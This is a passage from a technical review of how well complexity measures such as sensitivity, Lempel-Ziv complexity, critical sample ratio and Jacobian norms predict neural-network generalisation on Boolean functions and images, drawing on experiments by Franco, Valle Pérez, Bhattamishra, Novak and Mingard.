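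All three measures need the whole truth table to be exact, and each extra input doubles the table's length. With 20 inputs it has about a million rows, and with 30 more than a billion. Once the table exists, entropy takes a single pass through it, and Erturk and colleagues cite a method that computes the 1976 Lempel-Ziv measure in time that grows only slightly faster than the string's length. Minimising the Boolean expression is far slower. Bhattamishra and colleagues, who needed the expression sizes of many randomly initialised networks, could compute them only for inputs of up to ten bits. For larger inputs, only entropy is easy to estimate, by running the network on a few thousand random inputs and using the share of 1s in its outputs.

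## Measuring how easily outputs change: sensitivity and the critical sample ratio

Entropy and Lempel-Ziv complexity treat a truth table as a string, so they ignore which rows belong to similar inputs. Sensitivity measures compare the output for each input with the outputs for nearby inputs, and count a function as complex if these often differ. For Boolean functions, the distance between two inputs is the Hamming distance, the number of bits in which they differ. Reordering the rows of the truth table can change the Lempel-Ziv score, but it doesn't change these distances and so doesn't affect sensitivity. The same approach also works for images, where the truth table is too large to write out.

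### Average sensitivity

Take an input, flip one of its bits and check whether the output changes. Average sensitivity is the share of flips that change the output, over all inputs and all bits. Bhattamishra and colleagues define it as

S(f) = (1 / (n × 2ⁿ)) × Σₓ s(f, x),

where s(f, x) is the number of single-bit flips of the input x that change the output. Many papers leave out the division by *n*, so their values run from 0 to *n* instead of 0 to 1.

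A function of three bits has eight possible inputs and 8 × 3 = 24 possible flips. For majority, no single flip changes the output for 000 or 111. In each of the other six inputs, two bits agree, and flipping either of them changes the output. That makes 12 flips out of 24, or 1/2. The output of AND changes only between 111 and its three neighbours, which is six flips counting both directions, or 1/4. For the single variable x₃, only the eight flips of the third bit change the output, so the score is 1/3. Every flip changes the output of parity, so its score is 1.

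A function that ignores most of its inputs has low average sensitivity. If it depends on only *k* of its *n* inputs, its average sensitivity is at most *k*/*n*. For example, a function that copies one of its seven inputs has an average sensitivity of 1/7. As a partial converse, *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) cites a theorem by Ehud Friedgut that a function with low average sensitivity must be close to one that depends on few inputs.

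A random truth table scores about 1/2, because each neighbour has a different output about half the time. Parity is therefore twice as sensitive as a typical random function, although a very short program can compute it. Bhattamishra and colleagues note that low sensitivity implies low Kolmogorov complexity, but the reverse doesn't hold, as parity shows.

Average sensitivity is much easier to estimate than Boolean expression size. For inputs longer than ten bits, Bhattamishra and colleagues estimated it from 10,000 sampled bit strings, which let them study inputs of up to 200 bits. Unlike expression size, average sensitivity changes little when a function has a single exception. If a network copies the last of seven input bits but gives the wrong output for 1000000, its sensitivity rises only from 0.143 to 0.154.

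### Generalisation complexity

Franco (2001), in *A Measure for the complexity of Boolean functions related to their implementation*, proposed a sum of several terms. The first term, C₁, is average sensitivity. The second, C₂, is the share of input pairs two bits apart that have different outputs. Further terms cover larger distances, up to about half the number of inputs, but Franco's experiments use at most two, and so do Valle Pérez and colleagues:

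C(f) = C₁(f) + C₂(f).

The measure came out of Franco's earlier finding that the number of examples a network needs to generalise is closely related to the number of neighbouring inputs with opposite outputs. Franco added C₂ because functions generated in different ways could have the same C₁ and still differ in how well networks learned them. Franco and Anthony (2003) describe C₂ in *The influence of opposite examples and randomness on the generalization complexity* as, in a sense, a measure of a function's randomness or lack of structure.

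This description fits some functions better than others. Flipping two bits never changes parity, since the second flip undoes the effect of the first, so parity has a C₂ of 0. With three inputs, two of the three possible pairs of bits include x₃, so the single variable has a C₂ of 2/3. Majority has a C₂ of 1/2. The totals for all three functions are 1, but they are equal only with three inputs. With seven, the totals are 0.43 for a single variable, 0.63 for majority and 1 for parity.

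For functions of more than two inputs, C₂ can't reach 1. The inputs 000, 011 and 101 are all two bits apart from one another, and with only two possible outputs, at least two of the three must share one. Adding C₂ to C₁ also means that parity is no longer the most complex function. Franco's example of a most complex three-input function is the XOR of two inputs, ignoring the third. Its C₁ and C₂ are both 2/3, and their total of 4/3 is higher than parity's, although parity depends on all three inputs.

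### The critical sample ratio of a Boolean function

The critical sample ratio (CSR) began as a measure for image classifiers, and Valle Pérez and colleagues adapted it to Boolean functions. Their version is the fraction of inputs whose output can be changed by flipping a single bit. Each such input counts once, however many of its single-bit flips change the output.

| Function of three inputs | Average sensitivity | Generalisation complexity | Boolean CSR |
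|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single variable x₃ | 1/3 | 1 | 1 |
| AND | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Majority | 1/2 | 1 | 3/4 |
| Parity | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Boolean CSR gives the single-variable function x₃ the same maximum score as parity. Flipping the third bit always changes the output, so every input has a neighbour with a different output. CSR doesn't reflect that flipping either of the other two bits changes nothing. A function that copies one of a hundred inputs would still score 1.

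CSR also fails to separate simple functions from random ones. In a random seven-input function, the chance that all seven neighbours of an input share its output is 1 in 128, so the expected CSR is about 0.99, slightly below the score of 1 for copying one input. Errors can also lower the score. If a network copies the last input but returns 1 for 1000000, then 1000001 loses its only neighbour with a different output, and CSR falls from 1 to 127/128. A high Boolean CSR therefore gives very little information about complexity, although a low one does mean that the output is constant over large groups of neighbouring inputs.

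Grouping the single variable with parity makes sense in one setting. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) studies transformers, the networks behind current language models, with random weights. It proves that, for long enough inputs, the weight settings that give a Boolean CSR of 1, meaning that every input has at least one flip that changes the output, form a set of measure zero. Random sampling would therefore essentially never find one. The paper therefore predicts that transformers should be effectively unable to learn FIRST, the function that returns the first bit, even though it is trivial to describe.

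### The original measure for images

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, introduced CSR to measure how complex a network's decisions become during training. A classifier divides the space of possible images into regions, one or more for each class. If the boundaries between regions are densely packed, more images will lie close to one. An image x is critical if there is another image x̂ such that

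arg maxᵢ fᵢ(x) ≠ arg maxⱼ fⱼ(x̂) and |x̂ₚ − xₚ| ≤ r for every pixel p.

Here fᵢ is the network's score for class i, so "arg max" gives the predicted class. Under the second condition, all the pixels can change at once, each by at most r, so the permitted images fill a box around x. CSR is the share of images in a sample that are critical.

The definition compares predicted labels with each other and doesn't use true labels, so researchers can compute CSR from unlabelled images. If it used true labels, every misclassified image would count as critical even with its pixels unchanged, and CSR would partly count errors.

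Arpit and colleagues did use new images, though, from a validation set, which is held out to monitor training. This doesn't strictly meet the requirement that a complexity measure use no held-out data, although CSR doesn't need labels, which are usually harder to obtain than images. They also measured CSR on the training images, where it first rose and then fell. Training keeps moving the boundaries away from these images even after the network classifies them correctly, so CSR on the training images can fall while the boundaries elsewhere become more complicated.

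#### Searching the box

For a Boolean function, one can check every neighbour. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and the box around it contains far too many images to check. Arpit and colleagues used a method they call Langevin adversarial sample search, or LASS:

1. Start from the original image.
2. For each pixel, use the gradient to find whether a small increase would raise or lower one of the network's class scores, and move the pixel by 0.25 in the direction that raises it.
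3. Add a random amount to each pixel, equal to 0.2 times a draw from a standard normal distribution.
4. Move any pixel that is now more than r from its original value back to the edge of the box.
5. Compare the predicted class with the original prediction. If they differ, stop and count the image as critical. Otherwise repeat from step 2, up to a fixed number of times.

Suppose r is 0.3 and a pixel has the value 100. The gradient term adds 0.25 and the first random draw, −0.5, subtracts 0.1, so the pixel moves to 100.15. If the gradient term adds 0.25 again and the next draw is 1, which adds 0.2, the pixel moves to 100.60. That is outside the box, so step 4 returns it to 100.30.

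The search adds random noise because using the gradient alone could leave it stuck where the gradient is zero, even with a boundary close by. With noise, it can leave such points and explore more of the box.

If the search finds a nearby image that the network classifies differently, the original image is critical. The search can miss such an image even when one exists, so the measured critical sample ratio (CSR) is a lower limit on the true one. If one network's gradients are less helpful to the search than another's, its measured CSR may be lower even though just as many of its images are near a boundary.

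#### What happened to CSR during training

Arpit and colleagues trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and convolutional networks (a design suited to images) on CIFAR-10. They replaced some or all of the training data with noise, either by giving images random labels or by replacing the images with random pixels. They set r to 0.3, with pixel values running from 0 to 255. Ordinary image files can't store a change this small because they use whole numbers on that scale. Other values of r led to the same conclusions.

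On CIFAR-10, CSR rose gradually during training and then levelled off for both real data and pure noise, but it was much higher for noise. When Arpit and colleagues replaced 20% to 80% of the training data with noise, noisier data gave a higher CSR and a lower validation accuracy on both datasets.

With noisy labels, validation accuracy peaked before the network reached high accuracy on the training set. It then fell as the network fit the random labels, while CSR rose sharply. Arpit and colleagues conclude that networks learn simple patterns before they memorise noise. In the more recent *Memorization Through the Lens of Sample Gradients*, Ravikumar, Soufleri and colleagues similarly find that networks tend to learn the examples they memorise least early in training and the heavily memorised ones later.

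Going from 20% to 80% noise changes the training data as well as the network, so any measure that rises with noise would also correlate with worse generalisation. CSR passes the minimum test of separating real data from noise, but this doesn't show that it can predict which of two networks trained on the same data will generalise better.

A single training run is a fairer test because the data stay the same. CSR and validation error rise together once the network starts to fit the noise. Before that, CSR rises while validation accuracy improves, so stopping at the lowest CSR would mean choosing a barely trained network. CSR may better predict the generalisation gap, which is almost zero before training and tends to grow as the network fits the training set, but any quantity that rises steadily during training would also match this pattern. Arpit and colleagues present their results as training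 curves and don't report a correlation between CSR and the gap across networks.

Bhattamishra and colleagues found a similar rise in average sensitivity. They gave random labels to 1,000 bit strings of length 40 and trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design for processing sequences, until they fitted every label. Sensitivity rose throughout training in both designs, but the transformers ended with much lower sensitivity than the LSTMs. Because the labels were random, nothing could predict the labels of new strings, so the two designs generalised equally badly, with an expected error of 50%, despite the large difference in sensitivity.

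### The input-output Jacobian

CSR depends on whether *any* small change alters the predicted class. The size of a typical change in the output is easier to compute. A network's input-output Jacobian is a table of rates of change, with one row for each class and one column for each input value:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂pᵢ / ∂xⱼ, ‖J‖ = √(Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ²),

where pᵢ is the probability that the network assigns to class i, and xⱼ is the j-th input value. The quantity ‖J‖ is called the Frobenius norm. Suppose a network with two inputs and two classes has the rates 0.3 and −0.4 for one class and −0.3 and 0.4 for the other. The squares add up to 0.5, so the norm is about 0.71. If one adds small independent noise with variance 0.01 to each input, the expected squared change in the output is about 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. The norm thus plays the same role for continuous inputs as average sensitivity does for bits.

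Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, averaged this norm over test images, without using their labels, and compared it with the generalisation gap. They used only fully connected networks because the measurements took a lot of computation. In their largest experiment, they trained 335,671 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes. They varied the width from 1 to 65,536 units, the depth from 2 to 65 layers, the optimiser and several other settings. They then compared only the networks that fitted the training set perfectly or almost perfectly (2,160 on CIFAR-10 and 2,097 on CIFAR-100), to separate generalisation from the ability to fit the data.

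Networks with a lower Jacobian norm tended to have a smaller generalisation gap on both collections, and smaller experiments on other image data gave the same result. Novak and colleagues show this in scatter plots and call the relationship strong, but they don't give a correlation coefficient. Parameter counts would have been misleading here, because the network that generalised best on CIFAR-10 had about 10,000 times as many weights as the smallest one able to fit the training set.

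They also compared pairs of networks that differed in only one setting:

- real labels or random labels
- with or without data augmentation, which adds shifted and flipped copies of the training images
- ReLU or another activation function
- training on small batches of examples or on the whole training set at once

In each comparison, the option that led to better generalisation also led to a lower Jacobian norm. Comparing random with real labels changes the data, a limitation shared with Arpit and colleagues' noise experiments. The comparisons of activation functions and batch sizes keep the data fixed, so they are better evidence that the norm can distinguish between networks trained on the same task.

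A second measure in the same paper did worse. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into regions and computes a linear function in each, so Novak and colleagues counted how often the network switches regions as an image shifts sideways. The count matched generalisation in most of the paired comparisons but failed for batch size. It didn't generally correlate with the generalisation gap in the large experiment, because it depends heavily on how many units a network has. The Jacobian, by contrast, has the same number of entries for every network on a given task.

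#### Confidence and complexity

Among individual images, those with the very highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. Novak and colleagues derive an approximate explanation, in which the part of the norm that belongs to the true class is roughly proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the probability the network assigns to that class. This product is 0.25 when p is 0.5, and about 0.01 when p is either 0.99 or 0.01. The network's output therefore changes very little under small changes to an image when the network is confidently wrong, just as it does when the network is confidently right.

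This happens because of the softmax, the final step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities. Doubling all the raw scores doesn't change any predicted class, so it doesn't affect CSR or the error rate. But if a two-class network assigns 99% probability to one class for an image, doubling its scores reduces the Jacobian norm at that image by a factor of almost 50. A low norm can therefore mean that a network is confident rather than that its function is simple.

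Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, tested the effect on four convolutional designs trained on CIFAR-10. Alongside the Jacobian, they used a cheaper measure: add random noise to an image and record how much the output varies. These are the correlations with test loss, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship:

| Measure | On raw scores | After the softmax |
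|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.414 | 0.116 |
| Output variation under noise | 0.648 | 0.381 |

The Jacobian norm after the softmax, which Novak and colleagues used, did worst, yet they had also tried the raw scores and found them *less* predictive. The two experiments used different kinds of network, and Novak and colleagues predicted the gap in accuracy, while Forouzesh and colleagues predicted test loss. Larger raw scores increase both the loss on wrong answers and the measured variation in raw scores, so some of the 0.648 may reflect overconfidence. In a separate comparison of popular convolutional networks in many sizes, trained on part of CIFAR-10, Forouzesh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the logarithms of output variation and test loss. The strength of the relationship evidently depends a great deal on which networks one includes.

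#### Later work on the Jacobian

The measure is still in use, often under another name. *On residual network depth* (2025) defines "geometric complexity" as the average squared Frobenius norm of the input-output Jacobian over a dataset. *Penalizing Localized Dirichlet Energies in Low Rank Tensor Products* (2026) relates the same quantity to the volume of a function's graph, which is larger when the function has steep slopes, and cites Novak and colleagues among the evidence that the quantity correlates strongly with generalisation. Other papers add the norm to the loss as a penalty. *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation* (2025) compares a new penalty of this kind with three older ones, aiming to improve both generalisation and resistance to deliberately misleading images. Penalties test more directly than correlations whether sensitivity affects generalisation, because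 they change the sensitivity and keep the rest of the training set-up the same.

Recent work also helps explain why a network can have both a low Jacobian norm and a high CSR. *Neural Expansion* (2026) examined the Jacobian of a network's second-to-last layer on CIFAR-10 and found that only about 10 to 15 singular values were clearly above zero. Each singular value measures how strongly the layer responds to a change in one direction, so the layer responded noticeably in perhaps 15 directions out of 3,072. *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026) cites an earlier report of a similar pattern, a few large singular values after training, in both fully connected and convolutional networks. On average, random noise puts only about 0.5% of its squared length into any given 15 directions, so it mostly misses the ones the layer responds to, while a gradient search like LASS moves towards them.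 A network can therefore be almost unaffected by random noise and still have a differently classified image within the small box that CSR uses.

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* argues that the theory of average sensitivity is difficult to extend from bits to real-valued functions, and that in practice average sensitivity fails to capture the simplicity of large language models. The paper instead proposes noise stability, which measures how little a function's output changes when noise is added to all of its inputs at once.

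### When the target is sensitive

Low sensitivity can help a network generalise only if the true rule is also fairly insensitive. Novak and colleagues think their result holds because a small change to a photograph rarely changes what it shows. They warn against assuming the same of other tasks, such as weather forecasting, where a small difference in today's conditions may matter a great deal.

*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) studies a case where a preference for low sensitivity is harmful. A transformer has to learn a rule from bit strings in which some bits are wrong, though the labels are computed from the correct strings. Suppose the rule is AND of three bits, each bit has a 25% chance of being wrong, and all eight correct strings are equally likely. If the network sees 111, the chance that the correct string is also 111 is 0.75³, or about 42%. The chance that the correct string is 111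 is even lower for any other input, so the best prediction is always 0. A network that learns this constant function has an average sensitivity of 0 and predicts the labels of noisy strings as well as possible, but it has not learned the rule.

The paper proves that, for random functions with enough input bits, the best predictor for noisy inputs is on average less sensitive than the function itself. In tests on 3,200 randomly generated functions, each depending on only a few of its inputs, transformers tended to do worse at recovering the function as this difference in sensitivity grew.

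## Testing the measures against generalisation on Boolean functions

A truth table allows a direct test of a complexity measure. An experimenter picks a target function, computes its complexity, trains a network on some of the rows and measures its error on the others. Repeating this for many targets shows whether error rises with complexity. The usual baseline is an unbiased learner, which picks at random among all the functions that fit the training rows. Its error on the unseen rows averages 50% for any target, so a network has learned something useful only if its error is lower.

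A single run is weak evidence because, with 64 unseen rows, the unbiased learner's error varies by about 6 percentage points from run to run by chance alone. Experimenters therefore average over many runs with different starting weights and training rows.

### All the functions of four inputs

Franco tested average sensitivity on all 65,536 Boolean functions of four inputs, using a network with one hidden layer of seven units. For each function, Franco trained the network on 8 of the 16 rows of the truth table, used 4 more to decide when to stop training, and measured the error on the last 4. The final column gives the number of passes through the training data before training error fell to 25%.

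| Average sensitivity | Functions | Generalisation error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0–0.1 | 2 | 0% | 1 |
| 0.1–0.2 | 96 | 12% | 13 |
| 0.2–0.3 | 424 | 17% | 42 |
| 0.3–0.4 | 8,416 | 35% | 67 |
| 0.4–0.5 | 13,568 | 45% | 88 |
| 0.5–0.6 | 34,092 | 54% | 114 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 8,416 | 59% | 137 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 424 | 60% | 158 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 96 | 65% | 195 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 2 | 50% | 208 |

Error rises steadily with sensitivity until the last row, where it drops. Franco gives little weight to this drop because the row contains only two functions, parity and its opposite.

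With only four test rows, the error can only be 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and guessing would give a standard deviation of 25 points. Franco reports a spread of 23.8 points around the group averages, so most of that spread is probably noise. Adding the second term of generalisation complexity, which compares inputs two bits apart, reduced it only to 23.0 points. The averages for groups of thousands of functions are much more reliable than the result for any one function.

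### Why the average error is 50%

The average error over all 65,536 functions was 50%, and Franco proved that it has to be. For any target function, there is another that differs from it only on the row 1011. If that row is not in the training set, the training data are identical for both targets, so the network gives the same answer for 1011 in both cases, which is right for one target and wrong for the other. The same is true of every unseen row, so the error averages 50% over the whole set of functions. The argument works for any network and any training algorithm.

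A network that beats guessing on simple functions must therefore do worse than guessing on some others. In Franco's table, these are the functions with a sensitivity above 0.5. In Franco's first tests with eight inputs, the networks beat guessing on every function, so the tests had left out some harder ones. To find these, Franco started from parity and inverted whole blocks of its outputs, so that the function was parity in one region and the opposite of parity in the next. The resulting functions had a generalisation complexity of about 1.1, slightly above parity's score of 1. Networks with 1 to 45 hidden units all did slightly worse than guessing on them, with errors of 51% to 55%.

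The eight-input tests also compared different families of functions. One consisted of all 512 symmetric functions, whose output depends only on how many of the inputs are 1. Franco made two more by randomly altering the outputs of parity and of the constant functions. Error rose with average sensitivity within each family, but functions from different families could have different errors at the same sensitivity. With the second term included, the two random families showed the same relationship between complexity and error, and the symmetric functions differed only slightly. This is better evidence for the second term than the small change in spread with four inputs.

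Franco returned to the subject in a 2006 paper, which Valle Pérez and colleagues cite as evidence that generalisation complexity correlates well with generalisation error.

### Four measures on seven inputs

Valle Pérez and colleagues tested four measures on their network with seven inputs and two hidden layers of 40 units: Lempel-Ziv complexity, generalisation complexity, Boolean expression size and entropy. They averaged over 500 random choices of starting weights and training rows. Ordinary training often failed to fit the training rows, so they used a variant that trains more on recently misclassified examples and reached zero training error in almost all cases. Without it, the error on unseen rows would partly have reflected how hard the target was to fit.

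Average error rose with the target's complexity on all four measures. The paper plots the average as curves, with a shaded band for the spread, but gives no correlation coefficients, so the results don't establish which measure predicts error best. The results also don't include the critical sample ratio (CSR), although the paper defines it for Boolean functions and uses it in other experiments.

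The choice of targets probably favours the network. Valle Pérez and colleagues needed both simple and complex functions, and random truth tables are almost always complex, so they generated their targets by giving the same network random weights. Every target was therefore a function that this architecture produces fairly readily. When they used truly random functions instead, the network's error was equal to or higher than the unbiased learner's.

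The network did well even on some generated targets with the maximum Lempel-Ziv score. Valle Pérez and colleagues suggest that its preference for simple functions involves a stronger notion of simplicity than Lempel-Ziv complexity. These targets would then have some regularity that the network could use but the compression algorithm could not.

### Holding entropy fixed

A less interesting possible explanation for these trends is that only the share of 1s in the target matters. If a target outputs 1 on 13 of the 128 rows, a network that always outputs 0 gets about 10% of the rows wrong, although it has learned just which output is more common. A table with so few 1s has low entropy, and it also tends to have a low Lempel-Ziv score, a low sensitivity and a fairly short formula, so all four measures could correlate with error.

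To rule this out, Valle Pérez and colleagues repeated the experiment with a network of two hidden layers of 20 units, using only targets with 64 0s and 64 1s, which have the maximum entropy of 1.0. Always giving the same answer gets half the rows of these targets wrong. The network's error still varied considerably between targets, and it rose with both Lempel-Ziv complexity and generalisation complexity, the two measures they tested this way. Entropy cannot explain the variation because it was the same for every target. The arrangement of the 1s must therefore matter as well as their number, and both measures capture some of its effect.

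The error figures from this control are not comparable with those from the main experiment. Valle Pérez and colleagues drew the 64 training rows with replacement, so a typical training set had only about 50 different rows. They measured error over the whole table, including the training rows. A network that fitted its training rows and guessed all the others would therefore have an error of about 30%, compared with 50% on the unseen rows alone.

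The control again consists of scatter plots without correlation coefficients. The plots are good evidence that both measures help predict generalisation beyond what entropy alone predicts, but they don't show which measure is the better predictor. Expression size and CSR remain untested at fixed entropy.

### How far the measures agree

Functions that are simple on one measure tend to be simple on the others. Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their measures on functions from 100 million random settings of the network's weights. The measures all correlated with one another, though they differed in which regularities they captured. Bhattamishra and colleagues computed average sensitivity, entropy, CSR and expression size for 200,000 random transformers and LSTMs with seven-bit inputs, and found that sensitivity correlated significantly with the other three.

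The definitions guarantee some of this agreement. A bit flip that changes the output links an input with output 1 to an input with output 0, so average sensitivity can't exceed twice the share of the rarer output. A function with a sensitivity of 0.8, for example, must have at least 40% of each output, and so an entropy of at least 0.97. Its CSR must also be at least 0.8, because CSR counts an input in full if even one flip changes its output. High entropy and CSR don't guarantee high sensitivity, however. A function that copies one of its n input bits has an entropy and CSR of 1 but a sensitivity of only 1/n.

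These correlations make it hard to tell which measure explains why a network does well on simple targets. To separate the measures, one can hold one of them constant, as in the entropy control, or choose functions that are simple by one measure and complex by another. One can also keep the same targets and change the network's bias towards simple functions.

### Changing the network's preference for simple functions

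A network's simplicity bias is its tendency to compute simple functions far more often than complex ones. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of their 2023 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) point out that researchers could rarely change this bias in earlier work, so some other property of networks might have been responsible for their good generalisation.

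They changed the simplicity bias by using networks with the tanh activation function, an S-shaped alternative to ReLU, because larger random starting weights weaken the bias in these networks. They compared networks with ten hidden layers whose starting weights had a standard deviation of 1 or 8. They trained both kinds on 64 of the 128 rows until the networks made no training errors, using 1,000 different sets of starting weights.

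The networks with the weaker bias had much higher errors on simple targets. Both kinds did badly on very complex targets, because a preference for simple functions is little help there. Larger starting weights can also affect how training proceeds, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of simplicity bias. Still, it is stronger evidence than a correlation across targets, because both kinds of network had the same targets and amount of data.

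In another experiment, Mingard, Rees and colleagues set an upper limit on Lempel-Ziv complexity and discarded every learned function above it. They tested both kinds of network and the unbiased learner, with 100 training rows. If the limit was below the target's complexity, the learners typically couldn't fit the training data. Error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As the limit rose further, the unbiased learner's error grew roughly linearly, while the strongly biased network's error hardly changed because that network already tended to learn simple functions.

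The unbiased learner's result is the classical capacity argument on a small scale, since few functions have low Lempel-Ziv scores.

#### Limiting sensitivity

Average sensitivity has a similar justification, although it depends on the *maximum* sensitivity, the largest number of single-bit flips that change the output for any one input. Bhattamishra and colleagues use the fact that a function with maximum sensitivity *k* is fully determined by its outputs on the inputs within 2*k* bits of any chosen input. For seven-bit inputs and a maximum sensitivity of 1, that means 1 + 7 + 21 = 29 inputs, so at most 2²⁹ of the 2¹²⁸ possible functions qualify. A set this small gives a guarantee on error, but changing a single output can remove the guarantee. If a network copies its last input bit on every input except one, its maximum sensitivity can be 6 instead of 1, which is too high for the limit to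 exclude any functions.

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks* (2022) more directly relates the generalisation error of networks trained by gradient descent to the target's noise sensitivity, which measures how often random changes to the input alter the output. For some tasks where the training data leave out part of the input space, it also relates error to the influence of a bit, which is the share of inputs for which flipping that bit changes the output. The average influence of all the bits is the average sensitivity. The match is not always close, and the MLP-Mixer architecture did worse than influence predicted.

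### The complexity of the learned function

The complexity discussed so far has mostly been that of the target function, which is the same for every network trained on a task. Mingard, Rees and colleagues also measured the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the functions their networks learned. They trained 1,000 networks of each kind on each of three targets, which had complexity scores of 31.5, 66.5 and 101.5.

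The strongly biased networks most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the weakly biased ones typically learned more complex functions. Between the two kinds of network, lower complexity went with lower error. This need not hold among the strongly biased networks alone, because they already tend to be too simple.

More training data makes either mistake less likely. A function that is wrong on 10% of the rows has about a 19% chance of fitting 16 randomly chosen training rows, but only about a 0.1% chance of fitting 64. As the training set grows, the functions that still fit it get closer to the target, and their complexity is usually close to the target's too.

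Mingard, Rees and colleagues made similar scatter plots for CSR, using handwritten digits instead of Boolean functions. They trained networks on 1,000 MNIST images until the networks fit all the training labels, then plotted CSR against the error on 1,000 other images. They did this with the true labels and with 25% or 50% of the labels corrupted. The results resembled the Boolean ones. Networks with a stronger simplicity bias did much better with true labels, and their advantage shrank as the labels became noisier. These results partly make up for the missing CSR curve, but they don't test CSR on Boolean targets.

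### A network made of formulas

In *Characterising the Inductive Biases of Neural Networks on Boolean Data*, Mingard, Seier and colleagues (2025) designed a network whose weights correspond exactly to a logical formula. Every weight from the inputs to the hidden layer is −1, 0 or 1. Each hidden unit computes an AND of some inputs or their negations, and the output unit computes the OR of the hidden units. For example, one hidden unit in a network for majority computes "x₂ AND x₃". Its weights are 0, 1 and 1, and it subtracts 1 from the weighted sum, so it outputs 1 only if x₂ and x₃ are both 1.

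The matching complexity measure is the number of variables in the shortest such formula, counting repeats. Majority scores 6, because its formula joins three pairs of inputs. This number is also the smallest possible number of non-zero weights in the first layer, so a function-based measure and a weight-based measure give the same value, but only if the network uses the shortest formula. A trained network may have redundant units, which make the weight-based measure overestimate the complexity of its function.

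Mingard's (2025) doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks*, gives results for Boolean functions of seven inputs, with 16, 32, 64 or 96 training rows. The weights are too coarse for gradient descent to work on them directly, so the main training method makes random changes and mostly keeps those that reduce the loss. Test accuracy was high only for targets with short formulas. Weight decay, which in this network penalises long formulas, raised accuracy to 100% on some targets but did not help on the inherently complex ones.

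Searching for short formulas does not always work better than ordinary training. Ghoukasian and Kratsios (2026), in *Certifiably Interpretable Training of ReLU-MLPs for Boolean Tasks with Guaranteed Truth-Table Generalization*, built networks by fitting compact formulas to small groups of influential inputs and combining the formulas with XOR. On random functions that depend on only a few inputs, these networks beat conventionally trained ones in several settings with little data and lost to them in others. In the largest experiments, minimising a formula over all the inputs at once exceeded a three-hour time limit.

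### Parity as a test case

Parity is useful because the measures disagree about it. With seven inputs, its Lempel-Ziv score is 91, while typical random functions score about 126, so by this measure it should be easier than a random function. It scores about the same as random functions on entropy, CSR and generalisation complexity. Its average sensitivity is 1, twice the typical value, and its shortest formula in Mingard's measure has 448 variables, the most that any seven-input function can need. By those two measures, it should be harder than a random function.

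Mingard's results support the second group. The thesis uses parities of *k* of the seven inputs, whose shortest formulas have *k* × 2ᵏ⁻¹ variables:

| Inputs in the parity | Variables in the shortest formula | Result without weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | learned |
| 2 | 4 | learned |
| 3 | 12 | learned |
| 4 | 32 | learned |
| 6 | 192 | never better than guessing |
| 7 | 448 | never better than guessing |

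For parity of all seven inputs, more training data lowered test accuracy, probably because every neighbour of an unseen input has the opposite output. With 16 training rows, an unseen input has on average about one of its seven neighbours in the training set. With 96 rows it has more than five, and each of them pushes a network that tends to give similar inputs similar outputs towards the wrong answer. On a random function, the neighbours would carry no information. Parity is harder than a random function for this kind of network, as average sensitivity implies but Lempel-Ziv complexity does not.

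#### Transformers and LSTMs

The result depends on the type of network. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs on two versions of parity with 40-bit inputs. The output depended on all 40 bits in the first version, which has an average sensitivity of 1, and on only four bits in the second, which has an average sensitivity of 0.1. They trained the networks on 30,000 of the roughly one trillion possible inputs and tested them on 10,000 others.

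| Target | Average sensitivity | Transformers | LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of all 40 bits | 1 | struggled to fit or generalise | generalised well |
| Parity of 4 of the 40 bits | 0.1 | generalised well | fitted the training set, but close to guessing on new inputs |

Average sensitivity predicts the order of difficulty for transformers and gets it backwards for LSTMs. An LSTM reads the bits one at a time, so for full parity it only has to remember whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. When only four bits count, it must also keep track of its position to know which bits to ignore. Simplicity therefore depends partly on what a network can compute easily, and no score that depends on the target alone can take this into account. (The difference appears only with long inputs. With up to 20 bits, both designs learned both kinds of parity.)

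Transformers also generalised better than LSTMs on functions of a few bits other than parity. When Bhattamishra and colleagues gave 10% of the training examples wrong labels, transformers still learned all ten random functions tested, each of which depended on five of the 50 input bits. LSTMs fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, and their accuracy on new inputs was below 75%. On sparse majority functions and on copying one bit, LSTMs generalised well up to a certain input length, above which they again overfitted.

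In these experiments, the sensitivity of the *learned* function distinguished networks that generalised from those that overfitted. LSTMs that overfitted learned functions much more sensitive than the target, while transformers that generalised matched the target's sensitivity. These experiments compare networks trained on the same task, unlike those that vary the target.

Bhattamishra and colleagues nevertheless reject the idea that a preference for low sensitivity directly explains the transformers' success. One reason for caution is that transformers failed to generalise well on functions that depend on only five of their 100 input bits. These functions have an average sensitivity of at most 0.05, half that of the four-bit parity that the transformers learned. But there are about 75 million ways to choose five relevant bits from 100, compared with about 91,000 ways to choose four from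 40. Adding irrelevant inputs makes the relevant ones harder to find, even though it lowers average sensitivity.

They also tested a version of sensitivity on text, using networks that classified film reviews as positive or negative. They replaced words at random and recorded how often the predicted label changed. Networks whose predictions changed more often tended to have a larger generalisation gap. A variant that added noise to the numbers representing each word had no clear correlation with the gap, so the result depends on how one adapts bit flips to text.

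#### Failing to fit and failing to generalise

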